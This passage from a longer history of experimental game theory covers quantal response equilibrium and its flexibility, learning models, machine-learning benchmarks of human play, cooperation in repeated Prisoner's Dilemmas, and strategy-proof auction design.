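McKelvey and Palfrey took a different approach in 1995. Instead of limiting how far people reason about each other, they allowed people to make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better options more often but not always, and they correctly allow for how often the others make mistakes. In the usual "logit" version, the probability of choosing option *j* is

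*P*(*j*) = exp(*λ* × *u*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*λ* × *u*(*k*))

where *u*(*j*) is the expected payoff of option *j*, given how the other players actually behave, and the sum runs over all the options. The number *λ* measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. At *λ* = 0 they choose at random, and as *λ* grows the predictions approach a Nash equilibrium. Small mistakes are more common than expensive ones, which takes care of Harrison's complaint that experimenters were counting errors that cost subjects almost nothing.

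Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, collected games in which Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour well until the experimenter changes a payoff. One is a version of matching pennies, which subjects played only once. The payoffs are in cents, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

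In equilibrium both players choose each option half the time, and that is roughly what happened. Goeree and Holt then raised the row player's payoff for Top and Left from 80 to 320. Most people would expect more row players to choose Top. But in equilibrium the row player's probabilities have to keep the *column* player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs haven't changed. The row player should therefore still choose Top half the time. The column player should adjust instead. If he chooses Left with probability *q*, the row player is indifferent when

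320*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*)

so *q* falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

The column players came close to the equilibrium prediction, with 16% choosing Left. But 96% of the row players chose Top, although the equilibrium prediction was 50%. When Goeree and Holt lowered the row player's payoff for the Top-Left outcome to 44, only 8% chose Top, although the prediction was still 50%.

Logit QRE gets the direction right. When Top pays more, row players choose it more often. Column players respond by choosing Left less often, which makes Top less attractive again and limits the increase. Solving the two logit equations together for different values of *λ* gives the most extreme predictions the model can make if both players have the same *λ*:

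| Payoff for Top and Left | Top in Nash equilibrium | Most extreme logit QRE | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 85% | 96% |
| 44 | 50% | 35% | 8% |

The model explains most of the shift at 320 but only about a third of it at 44. Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash". It does so in this game, but it doesn't account for the full size of the shifts.

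Level-k does better here. A level-1 row player thinks Left and Right are equally likely, so he expects 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom and chooses Top. A level-2 column player expects this and chooses Right. In the 44-cent version, the level-1 row player expects 42 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, so he chooses Bottom, and the level-2 column player chooses Left. Both predictions are close to what people did.

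Level-k models fit O'Neill's card game much less well. Against random play, the second player wins three times in four by picking the joker, so a level-1 second player always picks it. A level-2 second player expects the first player to avoid the joker, so he always picks it too. O'Neill's second players picked the joker about 40% of the time. But level-k models are meant to describe how people play a game the first time they see it, and O'Neill's subjects played more than a hundred rounds.

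QRE has the opposite weakness. It assumes that players know how often others make mistakes, and nobody in the first round of Nagel's game could have known that the average would be 36.7. The assumption is more plausible for people who have had time to get used to each other. In a variant of the centipede game whose pile did not grow, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey found that QRE fitted the data better than a learning model and explained why players took more often as a match went on.

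### Learning from payoffs

Neither model describes how people get from their first guess to their last. Roth and Ido Erev proposed a simple account in 1995. Each player has a propensity for each strategy and chooses it with a probability proportional to that propensity. Whenever a strategy earns him something, he adds the payoff to its propensity. He doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs or even that there are other players.

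This was enough to explain why, in the experiments in four cities, bidders in the market game reached equilibrium within a few rounds and bargainers in the ultimatum game did not. A responder who accepts an offer of one dollar adds only 1 to his propensity to accept such offers, so he learns slowly that accepting pays. A proposer earns nothing when his low offer is refused but $5 when he offers half, so he quickly learns to offer more. By the time responders would have learned to accept a dollar, few proposers still offer it. In the market game, only the highest bidder earns anything, so low bids soon disappear. Roth and Erev got both results from the same learning rule, without assuming that anyone cares about fairness.

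This striking result doesn't make social preferences unnecessary. The rule takes the players' starting propensities as given, so it doesn't explain why responders refused low offers to begin with, or why responders in Blount's experiment refused less often when a random device had made the offer.

Reinforcement also leaves out people's ability to learn from choices they could have made but didn't. Most of Nagel's subjects won nothing in a typical round, so in Roth and Erev's model they would have had nothing to learn from, but they still learned. Nagel compared each loser's guess with the one that would have won, both as fractions of the previous average, and checked whether the player moved towards the better fraction in the next round. About 73% of the adjustments went the right way. A rule that players simply guess a smaller fraction each time would have been right for only 58%.

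Belief learning allows for this. A player keeps track of what his opponents have done, expects more of the same and chooses the best reply. This amounts to crediting every strategy with what it would have earned, whether or not he used it. Camerer and Ho combined the two ideas in 1999 in a model called experience-weighted attraction. In a simplified form, the attraction *A*(*j*) of a strategy after each round is

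new *A*(*j*) = *φ* × old *A*(*j*) + *w* × (what *j* earned or would have earned)

where *φ* is the share of past experience that the player retains. The weight *w* is 1 for the strategy he used and *δ* for the others. A player with *δ* = 0 learns only from what he receives, as in Roth and Erev's model, while one with *δ* = 1 treats missed payoffs exactly like real ones.

Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of *δ* were generally around one half, and the combined model mostly predicted better than either of the models it combines, although belief learning did better in some zero-sum games. But it has several numbers to estimate, and like Roth and Erev's model it needs a separate account of the first round. Because these models base choices only on past rounds, they also don't cover players who try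 to influence what others learn, such as a player who passes in the centipede game to encourage his opponent to pass next time.

In *Stochastic game theory*, Goeree and Holt (1999) saw these approaches as parts of one project. They argued that relaxing the assumptions of perfect rationality and perfect foresight gave much better explanations of people's first decisions, how they adjust and where they end up. The drawback is that researchers must now choose among several models, each with parameters to adjust.

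### A theory that can fit anything

That drawback turned out to be greatest for QRE. In QRE, each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The errors average zero, and drawing them independently for every option from a particular bell-like distribution gives the logit formula. But McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition allows other distributions. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that if researchers are free to choose the distribution, QRE can fit any behaviour in any single game, provided that people use every option at least occasionally.

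The idea of the proof is simple. Beliefs in a QRE are correct, so the observed choices of the other players determine the expected payoff of each option. It only remains to find errors that lead to the observed choices. In the matching pennies game with 320 cents, 16% of column players chose Left, so Top was worth 84.8 cents on average and Bottom 73.6. Suppose, contrary to what happened, that 96% of row players had chosen Bottom. Give Top no error, and give Bottom an error of +12 cents with a probability of 96% and −288 cents with a probability of 4%. The average error is zero, as the theory requires:

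0.96 × 12 − 0.04 × 288 = 0

But 96% of the time Bottom now appears to be worth 85.6 cents, more than 84.8, so the player chooses it. The same method works for the column player. QRE could therefore have explained the opposite of what Goeree and Holt found.

Such errors are implausible, but the general theory allows them. Haile and his colleagues showed that the problem remains even if the errors must be independent across options, or if every option must have the same distribution of errors. Requiring both at once, as nearly all applications had, does limit what the theory can fit, but how much depends on the game. In one game with three options that McKelvey and Palfrey had studied, one option is a bad choice unless errors are very large. Logit QRE then allows almost any split between the other two, as long as people choose the equilibrium option at least as often as its rival, so a close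 fit in that game is very little evidence for the theory. In the matching pennies games, by contrast, a single *λ* for both players rules out the observed 96% and 8%.

Researchers' responses to such failures are also worrying. When a single *λ* did not fit games with unequal payoffs, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber let each player have a different *λ*. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the assumption of independent and identically distributed errors in another matching pennies game, then fitted the data by adding a parameter for risk aversion. Either change may be correct. But each makes the model less likely to fail the next test, and a reader can't tell from the improved fit whether the theory has become more accurate or only more flexible.

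Most of Haile and colleagues' paper is about how to test QRE properly, not why to abandon it. One way is to require that people choose options with higher expected payoffs more often than options with lower ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey made this part of regular QRE in 2005. This requirement excludes the made-up example above, in which most people choose the worse option, but allows the real results, in which most people chose the better option, Top at 320 cents and Bottom at 44.

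A stronger test is to keep the errors the same when the payoffs change. If raising the payoffs then makes one option more attractive relative to the others, people must choose it more often. With only two options, this means that the share of people choosing Top can never fall as its advantage over Bottom grows. Given what the column players did, the row players in the three matching pennies games faced these choices:

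| Payoff for Top and Left | Advantage of Top over Bottom | Share choosing Top |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | −4.8 cents | 8% |
| 80 | −1.6 cents | 48% |
| 320 | +11.2 cents | 96% |

The shares rise with the advantage, so the row players pass, but putting three numbers in the right order is not a demanding test. The steepness of the rise explains why a single *λ* failed. In the game with 320 cents, 16% of column players chose Left, even though this meant giving up 37 cents on average. The row players behaved as though they were about six times as sensitive to payoffs as the column players.

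Researchers can also remove an option. If the errors stay the same and the other players' behaviour doesn't change, people should choose each remaining option at least as often as before. In most games, however, the other players will notice that an option has gone and change what they do. Haile and his colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using games in which the opponent's payoffs don't depend on the subject's choice, so the opponent has no reason to react.

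All of these tests compare games, which few researchers had done at the time. Researchers typically estimated a new *λ* for each version of a game. Monica Capra and colleagues did explain changes in behaviour across versions of one game with a single distribution of errors. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution in auctions, and Camerer, Ho and Chong reported that it predicted poorly across different games. One reason may be that errors grow with the amounts at stake, so that a ten-cent mistake is as easy to make when playing for $5 as a one-cent mistake when playing for 50 cents. That is plausible, but without a rule for how fast errors grow, researchers would still have to estimate a new *λ* for each version of a game.

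### Neural networks as a yardstick

A model may predict people's choices better than Nash equilibrium does and still miss most of what is predictable about them. To measure how much it misses, researchers need to know how accurate the best possible prediction would be. Machine learning can give a rough estimate, because an algorithm trained on thousands of choices can use any pattern that improves its predictions, whether or not the pattern makes sense to a theorist.

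In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang used this idea to study how people play a game the first time. They trained an algorithm on past experiments and looked at the games where it predicted play correctly and the economic models did not. This led them to add a single parameter for risk aversion to the best economic model, which improved its predictions. They then had people play new computer-generated games, and predicted play even better with a decision tree that chose which of two economic models to use for each game.

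Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player, about 17 times as many games as the largest earlier collection. They recruited 4,900 people online and collected 93,460 decisions by giving each person 20 games against changing opponents, without revealing any results between games. They then trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal weights, to predict from the payoffs alone how many people would choose each option.

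Zhu and his colleagues scored each theory by its "completeness". Guessing at random scores 0% and the neural network scores 100%, so a theory that closes half the gap between them scores 50%.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with errors that vary from game to game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning and errors that both vary from game to game | 97% |

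Nash equilibrium therefore captures about a quarter of the predictable behaviour, and a combination of three ideas from behavioural game theory captures about four fifths. The combination assumes a level-1 player, who treats the opponent's choice as a coin toss, so most of what the network could predict about people's first moves can be explained with hardly any reasoning about the other player.

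To close the rest of the gap, Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the size of people's errors from each game's payoffs. Errors were larger in games that are harder to work out, for instance because reaching the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning or because each option is better in some respects and worse in others. This difficulty affected people's own choices more than their guesses about how accurately others would choose.

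Haile and his colleagues had warned about letting errors vary from game to game. A researcher who picks a new *λ* after looking at each result can always improve the fit. Zhu's network also let errors vary, but it had to predict them in games it had not seen during training, where it could have failed. The 97% came from a neural network, however, so it doesn't mean that anyone can write down a theory that accurate.

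The researchers therefore reduced the network's rule to an index of how complicated a game is, and tested it on 500 new games with new subjects. People took longer over games rated more complicated and were less sure they had chosen well. Both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for only about 5% of the variation in either measure.

The percentages also depend on which games and rounds are studied. Zhu and his colleagues included only types of games with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which excludes games like matching pennies. They also studied only first encounters, where Nash equilibrium has always predicted behaviour least accurately. In Nagel's groups, its predictions were far off in the first round and much closer by the fourth, so a study that scored only last rounds would probably rank the theories differently.

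## 1978 to 2018: Repeated games and the problem of too many equilibria

The theory of repeated games allows almost as wide a range of behavior as quantal response equilibrium does, even when nobody makes mistakes. If two people may keep meeting, there are often equilibria in which they cooperate in every round, in no round, or in almost any pattern in between. Experimenters could hardly refute the theory, so they looked for a rule that predicts which equilibrium people will reach, and tested that.

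### Why an uncertain end allows cooperation

Economists use four letters for the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *T*, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting against someone who cooperates. *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate, and *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect. *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating with someone who defects. In every Prisoner's Dilemma *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Suppose the payoffs are 50, 40, 25 and 12 points, in that order.

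If both players know which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. If the game instead continues after each round with probability *δ*, no round is certain to be the last, and a player who defects in any round risks losing future cooperation. Nash had told Flood something similar about the experiment at RAND.

The harshest way to punish defection is the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Players reach the second round with probability *δ*, the third with probability *δ*², and so on, so someone who cooperates with a grim player earns on average

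*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*)

If he defects instead, he gets *T* once and *P* in any later rounds, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating pays at least as well if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.40. Defecting gains 10 points now and loses 15 in every later round. At *δ* = 0.40, the expected number of later rounds is two thirds, so the expected loss is also 10 points.

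Above the threshold, two grim players are in equilibrium. So are two players who always defect, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. There are many other equilibria. For instance, the players might agree that Row defects in every third round while Column still cooperates. Row then averages 43.3 points a round and Column 30.7. Column will accept this unequal split if *δ* is close enough to 1, because he would get only 25 a round if they both defected from then on. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, or the game is likely enough to continue, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each gets more than he could guarantee himself alone.

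The economist Jean Tirole called this "an embarrassment of riches". Many economists dealt with it by assuming that people cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; final version 2018), concludes that the experiments contradict this assumption. The theory by itself makes a firm prediction only below the threshold, where mutual cooperation should not last.

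### Bringing an endless game into the laboratory

Experimenters can approximate an endlessly repeated game by stopping it at random. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan told their subjects the probability that there would be another round. The cooperation rate in the first round rose from 19% when that probability was 0.105 to 30% at 0.5 and 36% at 0.895. Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tried twelve payoff tables with the same three probabilities, and cooperation rose from 18% to 37% and then fell to 29% as the probability increased. In both studies people cooperated more on average where cooperation could be an equilibrium, but Roth later called the results "equivocal".

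The designs had some weaknesses. Subjects played against the experimenter, who followed either grim or tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Subjects' pay was not proportional to their points. The 1978 study gave a prize to the best player, and someone who wants to finish first may play differently from someone who wants as many points as possible. Perhaps most importantly, subjects played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, so they had no chance to learn how such games tend to go.

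Better pay did not immediately make the effect of repetition larger. In 1994 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal compared contributions to a common fund in single encounters and in a repeated game with a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round. Contributions rose from 29% in single encounters to 40% in the repeated game. They wrote that repetition does make people more cooperative, "but not by much."

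### Dice against fixed lengths

Even a large increase in cooperation would have been ambiguous, because a higher probability of continuing also makes the game longer on average, and people may cooperate more in long games whether or not the end is uncertain. Dal Bó separated the two explanations in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), using sessions with 390 students in Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, one student publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, the games had a fixed length equal to the average length of the dice games, which is two rounds for a continuation probability of 1/2 and four for 3/4.

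Students earned money for every point and never met the same opponent in two games. Dal Bó also arranged the pairings so that nothing a student did in one game could affect people he would meet later. From the fourth game onwards, students cooperated at these rates:

| | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, probability 3/4 | 46% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 11% |
| Dice, probability 1/2 | 31% | 13% |
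| Exactly two rounds | 13% | — |

In single-round games, cooperation was about 10%. Students who knew the fourth round was the last therefore cooperated in it about as rarely as people who would meet only once. Games with a known last round and games ended by dice had the same expected number of rounds, so length alone cannot explain the difference in cooperation between them. The comparison assumes that students understood the dice. In a separate experiment, 93% of subjects guessed the average length correctly or guessed too low, so it is unlikely that they cooperated because they expected too many rounds.

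Dal Bó then tested the threshold with two payoff tables, both with *T* = 100 and *S* = 10. In the first table, *R* was 65 and *P* was 35, which gives a threshold of 35/65, or 0.54. In the second, *R* was 75 and *P* was 45, which gives 25/55, or 0.45. With a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in that game and 3% in the first. In single-round games, the second table produced slightly less mutual cooperation than the first, so the students who played it were not simply more cooperative.

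A more detailed prediction had less support. Players can still take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium in the first game but not in the second, so rounds in which exactly one player cooperated should have been more common in the first. They were slightly more common, at 29% against 26%, but this could easily be chance.

### How much trust cooperation needs

Students in the second game could have cooperated in every round, yet in most rounds at least one of them defected. The first threshold cannot explain this because it assumes that each player is sure the other will cooperate. A real player may doubt this and so must also consider the sucker's payoff, which the first threshold leaves out.

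Suppose a player considers only two strategies, grim and always defecting. With *T* = 50, *R* = 40, *P* = 25 and *S* = 12, his average total for the whole game is:

| | *δ* = 1/2, other plays grim | *δ* = 1/2, other always defects | *δ* = 3/4, other plays grim | *δ* = 3/4, other always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play grim | 80 | 37 | 160 | 87 |
| Always defect | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |

At both probabilities the game has become a stag hunt, in which grim is the best reply to grim and defecting is the best reply to defecting. If the other player is equally likely to use either strategy, grim earns 58.5 points on average at *δ* = 1/2 and defecting earns 62.5. At *δ* = 3/4, grim earns 123.5 and defecting earns 112.5.

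John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1988 that people in games like the stag hunt choose the strategy that does better against such an even chance. They called it "risk dominant". (In the hunters' game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hare is risk dominant.) Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo applied the idea to repeated games in 2001. Grim does at least as well as defecting against an even chance if

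*R*/(1 − *δ*) + *S* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*) + *P*/(1 − *δ*)

The terms in *δP* cancel. Moving *S* and *P* to the other sides gives (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* − *S*, or

*δ* ≥ 1 − (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*)

With the payoffs in the table, the second threshold is 1 − 15/38, or about 0.61. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at both *δ* = 1/2 and *δ* = 3/4, but it is the safer choice only at *δ* = 3/4.

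Lowering *S* alone raises the second threshold but doesn't change the first. Blonski, Spagnolo and Peter Ockenfels found that changing *S* affected cooperation. But the first threshold seems to matter too. In both of Dal Bó's payoff tables, *R* − *P* is 30 and *T* − *S* is 90, so the second threshold is 2/3. At *δ* = 1/2, cooperation was therefore not the safer choice in either game. Of the two thresholds, only the first distinguishes the game with 19% mutual cooperation from the one with 3%.

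### Up to 77 games per person

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds on people with much more practice. Each of their 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with the same payoffs throughout and a new random partner for every game. *T*, *P* and *S* were 50, 25 and 12. Dal Bó and Fréchette set *R* at 32, 40 or 48 and *δ* at 1/2 or 3/4, for six conditions. The table below also gives the "trust needed", which is how likely the other player must be to be cooperative for grim and always defecting to have the same expected payoff.

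| *R* | *δ* | Can be an equilibrium | Safer choice | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No | No | Never enough | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | Yes | No | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | Yes | No | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | 16% | 57% | 85% |

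With *R* at 40, students cooperated less in their first game when the game was more likely to continue, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. Over all games, the cooperation rate was 61% when the game was more likely to continue and 19% when it was less likely, which fits the theory. A researcher who had stopped after one game per person, as the early experimenters did, could have concluded that future rounds hardly mattered.

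When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, its share of opening moves fell from 29% in the first ten rounds of a session to under 6% about a hundred rounds later. When it could be an equilibrium but was not the safer choice, its share fell from 31% to 22%. When it could be an equilibrium and was also the safer choice, its share rose from 47% to 71%.

These results contradict both the assumption that people cooperate whenever they can do so in equilibrium and theories in which even very patient players end up defecting. Risk dominance predicted behavior better, but not well enough to serve as a yes-or-no rule. With *R* at 48 and *δ* at 1/2, cooperation was the safer choice, yet students opened with it only 39% of the time. More practice might not have changed this. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated much longer sessions, and cooperation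 in this condition stayed at around 40%.

They therefore suggested measuring how much trust cooperation needs. This measure ranks the six conditions almost in order of cooperation, with only the 81% and 72% conditions swapped. But they proposed it after seeing these results, so the good fit did not test it.

Cooperation rates do not show why people cooperate. If students had cooperated more at a higher *δ* but never punished defectors, the theory would have predicted the right numbers for the wrong reason. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated which of six strategies best explained the students' moves late in the sessions. Always defecting and tit-for-tat accounted for 80% of the data. The method can find only strategies that researchers put on the list, but tit-for-tat does punish defection, as the theory requires. (It isn't a subgame-perfect strategy, though, so people did not follow the theory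 exactly.)

### Pooling fifteen papers

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette put the original data from 15 papers together, with 2,415 subjects, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. About two thirds of the choices came from papers that one or both of them had written, but they report that their main results also hold in other researchers' data. Subjects opened with cooperation at these rates:

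| | First game | Seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% |
| Cooperation is not the safer choice | 36% | 16% |
| Cooperation is the safer choice | 54% | 56% |

Experience widened both gaps, mostly because people learned to defect where cooperation was unlikely to work. The survey also estimated how practice would have changed Roth and Murnighan's 1978 result. Raising the probability of continuing from 0.105 to 0.895 would have increased first-round cooperation by only 13 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points, from 20% to 81%, by the fifteenth. Roth and Murnighan observed an increase of 17 points, close to the first-game estimate, so their weak result was probably correct for beginners.

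In one condition that Blonski and his colleagues tested, very few people cooperated even though cooperation could be an equilibrium. The loss from cooperating with a defector was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The value of *δ* was 3/4, above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5 but below the second threshold of 0.9.

### A test with a known end

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017; final version 2018) took the measure of trust from games with an uncertain end and applied it to games in which everyone knows which round is last. People often cooperate in such games despite backward induction, and earlier studies disagreed about whether experience makes them cooperate less. Selten and Rolf Stoecker had found that experienced pairs began to defect earlier in the game, while Andreoni and Miller had found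 that they began later.

Many researchers believed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues noticed another possible explanation. A longer game offers more rounds of mutual cooperation, but a grim player still risks the sucker's payoff only once. In a game of *H* rounds, grim and always defecting pay the same if the chance that the other player is cooperative equals

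(*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + *H*(*R* − *P*) − (*T* − *P*)]

so the trust needed falls as *H* grows. (This compares just two strategies. A player who expects to meet grim can do better than either by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.)

To separate the explanations, Embrey and colleagues used payoffs that made cooperation easy or difficult, and games of four or eight rounds. The trust needed was about 85% in the short difficult game and 19% in the long easy one. It was about 40% in both the long difficult game and the short easy one. If people cooperate because reasoning back through more rounds is hard, they should cooperate more in the long difficult game than in the short easy one. If their cooperation depends on the trust needed instead, they should open with cooperation about equally often in both.

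Subjects played 20 or 30 games each. In the two games that needed about 40% trust, first-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, and the games did not differ significantly overall. First-round cooperation fell with practice in the short difficult game and rose to nearly 90% in the long easy one. Three sessions per condition are too few to rule out a small effect of length, but the results favour trust over difficulty in reasoning as the explanation.

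This test was more demanding than any earlier test of the folk theorem. Economists had taken risk dominance from the theory of simpler games, found that it worked only partly in repeated games, and replaced a yes-or-no rule with a measure of degree. The measure then predicted that two quite different games would produce similar behaviour, and a large difference in behaviour would have counted against it.

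The experiment also helped to explain why the earlier studies disagreed. With practice, people came to cooperate up to some round, as long as the other player did, and then defect for good. Beginners switched back and forth more often, so learning this strategy often made them cooperate more in the early rounds. But the best reply to someone who starts defecting in round five is to start in round four, so cooperation also began to break down from the end of the game. The payoffs, the length of the game and the number of games people played determined which effect was more visible. Backward induction correctly predicted the direction of change in the late rounds, but even after 30 games in the long easy condition the breakdown had not reached the first round. In simulations of much longer play, cooperation in such favourable conditions declined slowly and did not become negligible.

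Earlier explanations of why people cooperate in games with a known end had mostly relied on their motives, such as altruism, or on their wish to be thought cooperative. Russell Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) tested both and found that neither altruism nor reputation alone could explain their results. The measure of trust shows how cooperative the other player must be, but it doesn't explain why anyone would expect him to be that cooperative.

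### Where the rule still predicts poorly

The rule does worst when cooperation is the safer choice but cooperating with a defector still brings a large loss. In one of Blonski and colleagues' conditions, *δ* was 7/8 and that loss was three and a half times the gain from mutual cooperation. Cooperating was the better choice for anyone who thought their partner was more than 35% likely to cooperate, yet by the seventh game only about a third of subjects opened by cooperating. In another experiment with the same *δ*, where the loss was a third of the gain, 86% did. The one-third figure comes from a single session of 20 people, so it may be unusual, but it is close to the 39% that Dal Bó and Fréchette found when the threshold was 38%.

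Researchers also do not know whether trust needed is a better measure than how far *δ* lies above the second threshold. The two have a correlation of −0.92 across the pooled experiments, which is too close for the data to show which predicts better. New experiments could separate them by using payoffs for which the two measures give different predictions. Researchers cannot use either measure to predict what share of people will cooperate until they fit a curve to earlier results, and Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) still considered it unclear exactly what people do in these games.

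Chance makes prediction even harder. In the pooled data, a subject was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if his previous partner had done so, even though he was usually now playing someone else. He was also about six points more likely to cooperate at the start if his last game had happened to run for 15 rounds instead of five. Neither event changes the payoffs or the probability of continuing, so cooperation requires as much trust as before. But a group that starts with about that much trust may learn to cooperate after a few long games with cooperative partners, or to defect after a few short games with partners who defect.

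## 1986 to 2017: Auctions and matching systems designed with the laboratory

Experimenters studying repeated games took the rules as given and tried to predict which equilibrium people would reach. A government that sells oil leases, or a company that sets up oversight of its AI systems, can choose the rules. Ideally it would choose rules under which a player's best move does not depend on how much he trusts the other players. Theorists already knew some rules with this property, and the laboratory was a good place to compare them with other rules, because real markets seldom differ in their rules alone. For example, as McKinney and Roth point out, auctioneers use different methods to sell cattle and flowers, but the goods are also very different.

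### Bidding one's true value

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is then a dominant strategy, in the slightly weaker sense that no other bid ever does better and any other bid sometimes does worse. Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder. His profit depends on the highest rival bid:

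| Highest rival bid | He bids $8 | He bids $10 | He bids $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $9 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $11 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |

If a bidder values the item at $10, bidding $12 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and $12, and then he wins at a loss. Bidding $8 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $8 and $10, and then he misses a profit. The same argument works for any value, because a bidder's own bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays.

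In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left. The winner pays the price at which the last rival quit. Bidders' dominant strategy is to stay in until the price reaches the item's value to them. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid in a second-price sealed-bid auction, so theory treats the two auctions as equivalent when bidders know their own values.

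Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that prices in ascending auctions closely matched the theory after a brief period of learning. In sealed-bid auctions, prices stayed above the predicted level, even though the experimenters wrote all the bids on a blackboard after each auction and posted the winner's profit, as EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* describes.

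The comparison used only two groups of bidders in each format, but later experiments were consistent with it. In the second-price auctions reported in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993), 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% were within five cents of it.

One possible reason, which Harrison gave for other auctions, is that mistakes cost very little. Suppose three rivals bid their true values, which are spread evenly between $0 and $20. A bidder with a value of $10 who bids $11 will win at a loss about once in 24 auctions, and will lose about two cents per auction on average. David Cooper and Hanming Fang found that subjects became less likely to overbid after overbidding had cost them money, but that it seldom did.

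However, staying in a clock auction until $11 costs the same two cents, and people rarely do it. Spite or pleasure in winning should also affect both auctions equally. The explanation therefore has to involve how people see the decision. EconPort suggests that a high sealed bid seems to improve the chance of winning without raising the price, since someone else's bid sets it. In a clock auction, a bidder who is still in at $10.50 can see that winning now would mean losing money. Harstad's *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (2000) supports this explanation. Overbidding persisted among people with experience in second-price auctions, but people who had bid in an ascending auction came closer to bidding their true values.

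Overbidding matters less if the seller mainly wants the item to go to the person who values it most. When everyone overbids by the same amount, that person still wins. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a reanalysis of Kagel and Levin's data, found that subjects overbid just as often as time went on, but by more similar amounts, so efficiency rose.

### When is a good strategy obvious?

Thirty years after the first comparison, *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a definition that distinguishes the two auctions. Economists call rules strategy-proof if revealing true preferences is a dominant strategy for every player. Li calls a strategy *obviously* dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst outcome of keeping to it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

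Suppose a bidder in a clock auction values the item at $10. When the price is $7, quitting earns nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at $10 earns nothing at worst. When the price is $11, quitting earns nothing, and staying in can't earn more. The right move is obvious in both cases. In a sealed auction, a bidder who bids $10 could lose and earn nothing, while one who bids $11 could win and earn $9 if the second-highest bid is $1. Bidding $10 is still dominant, but it isn't obviously dominant because its worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of bidding $11.

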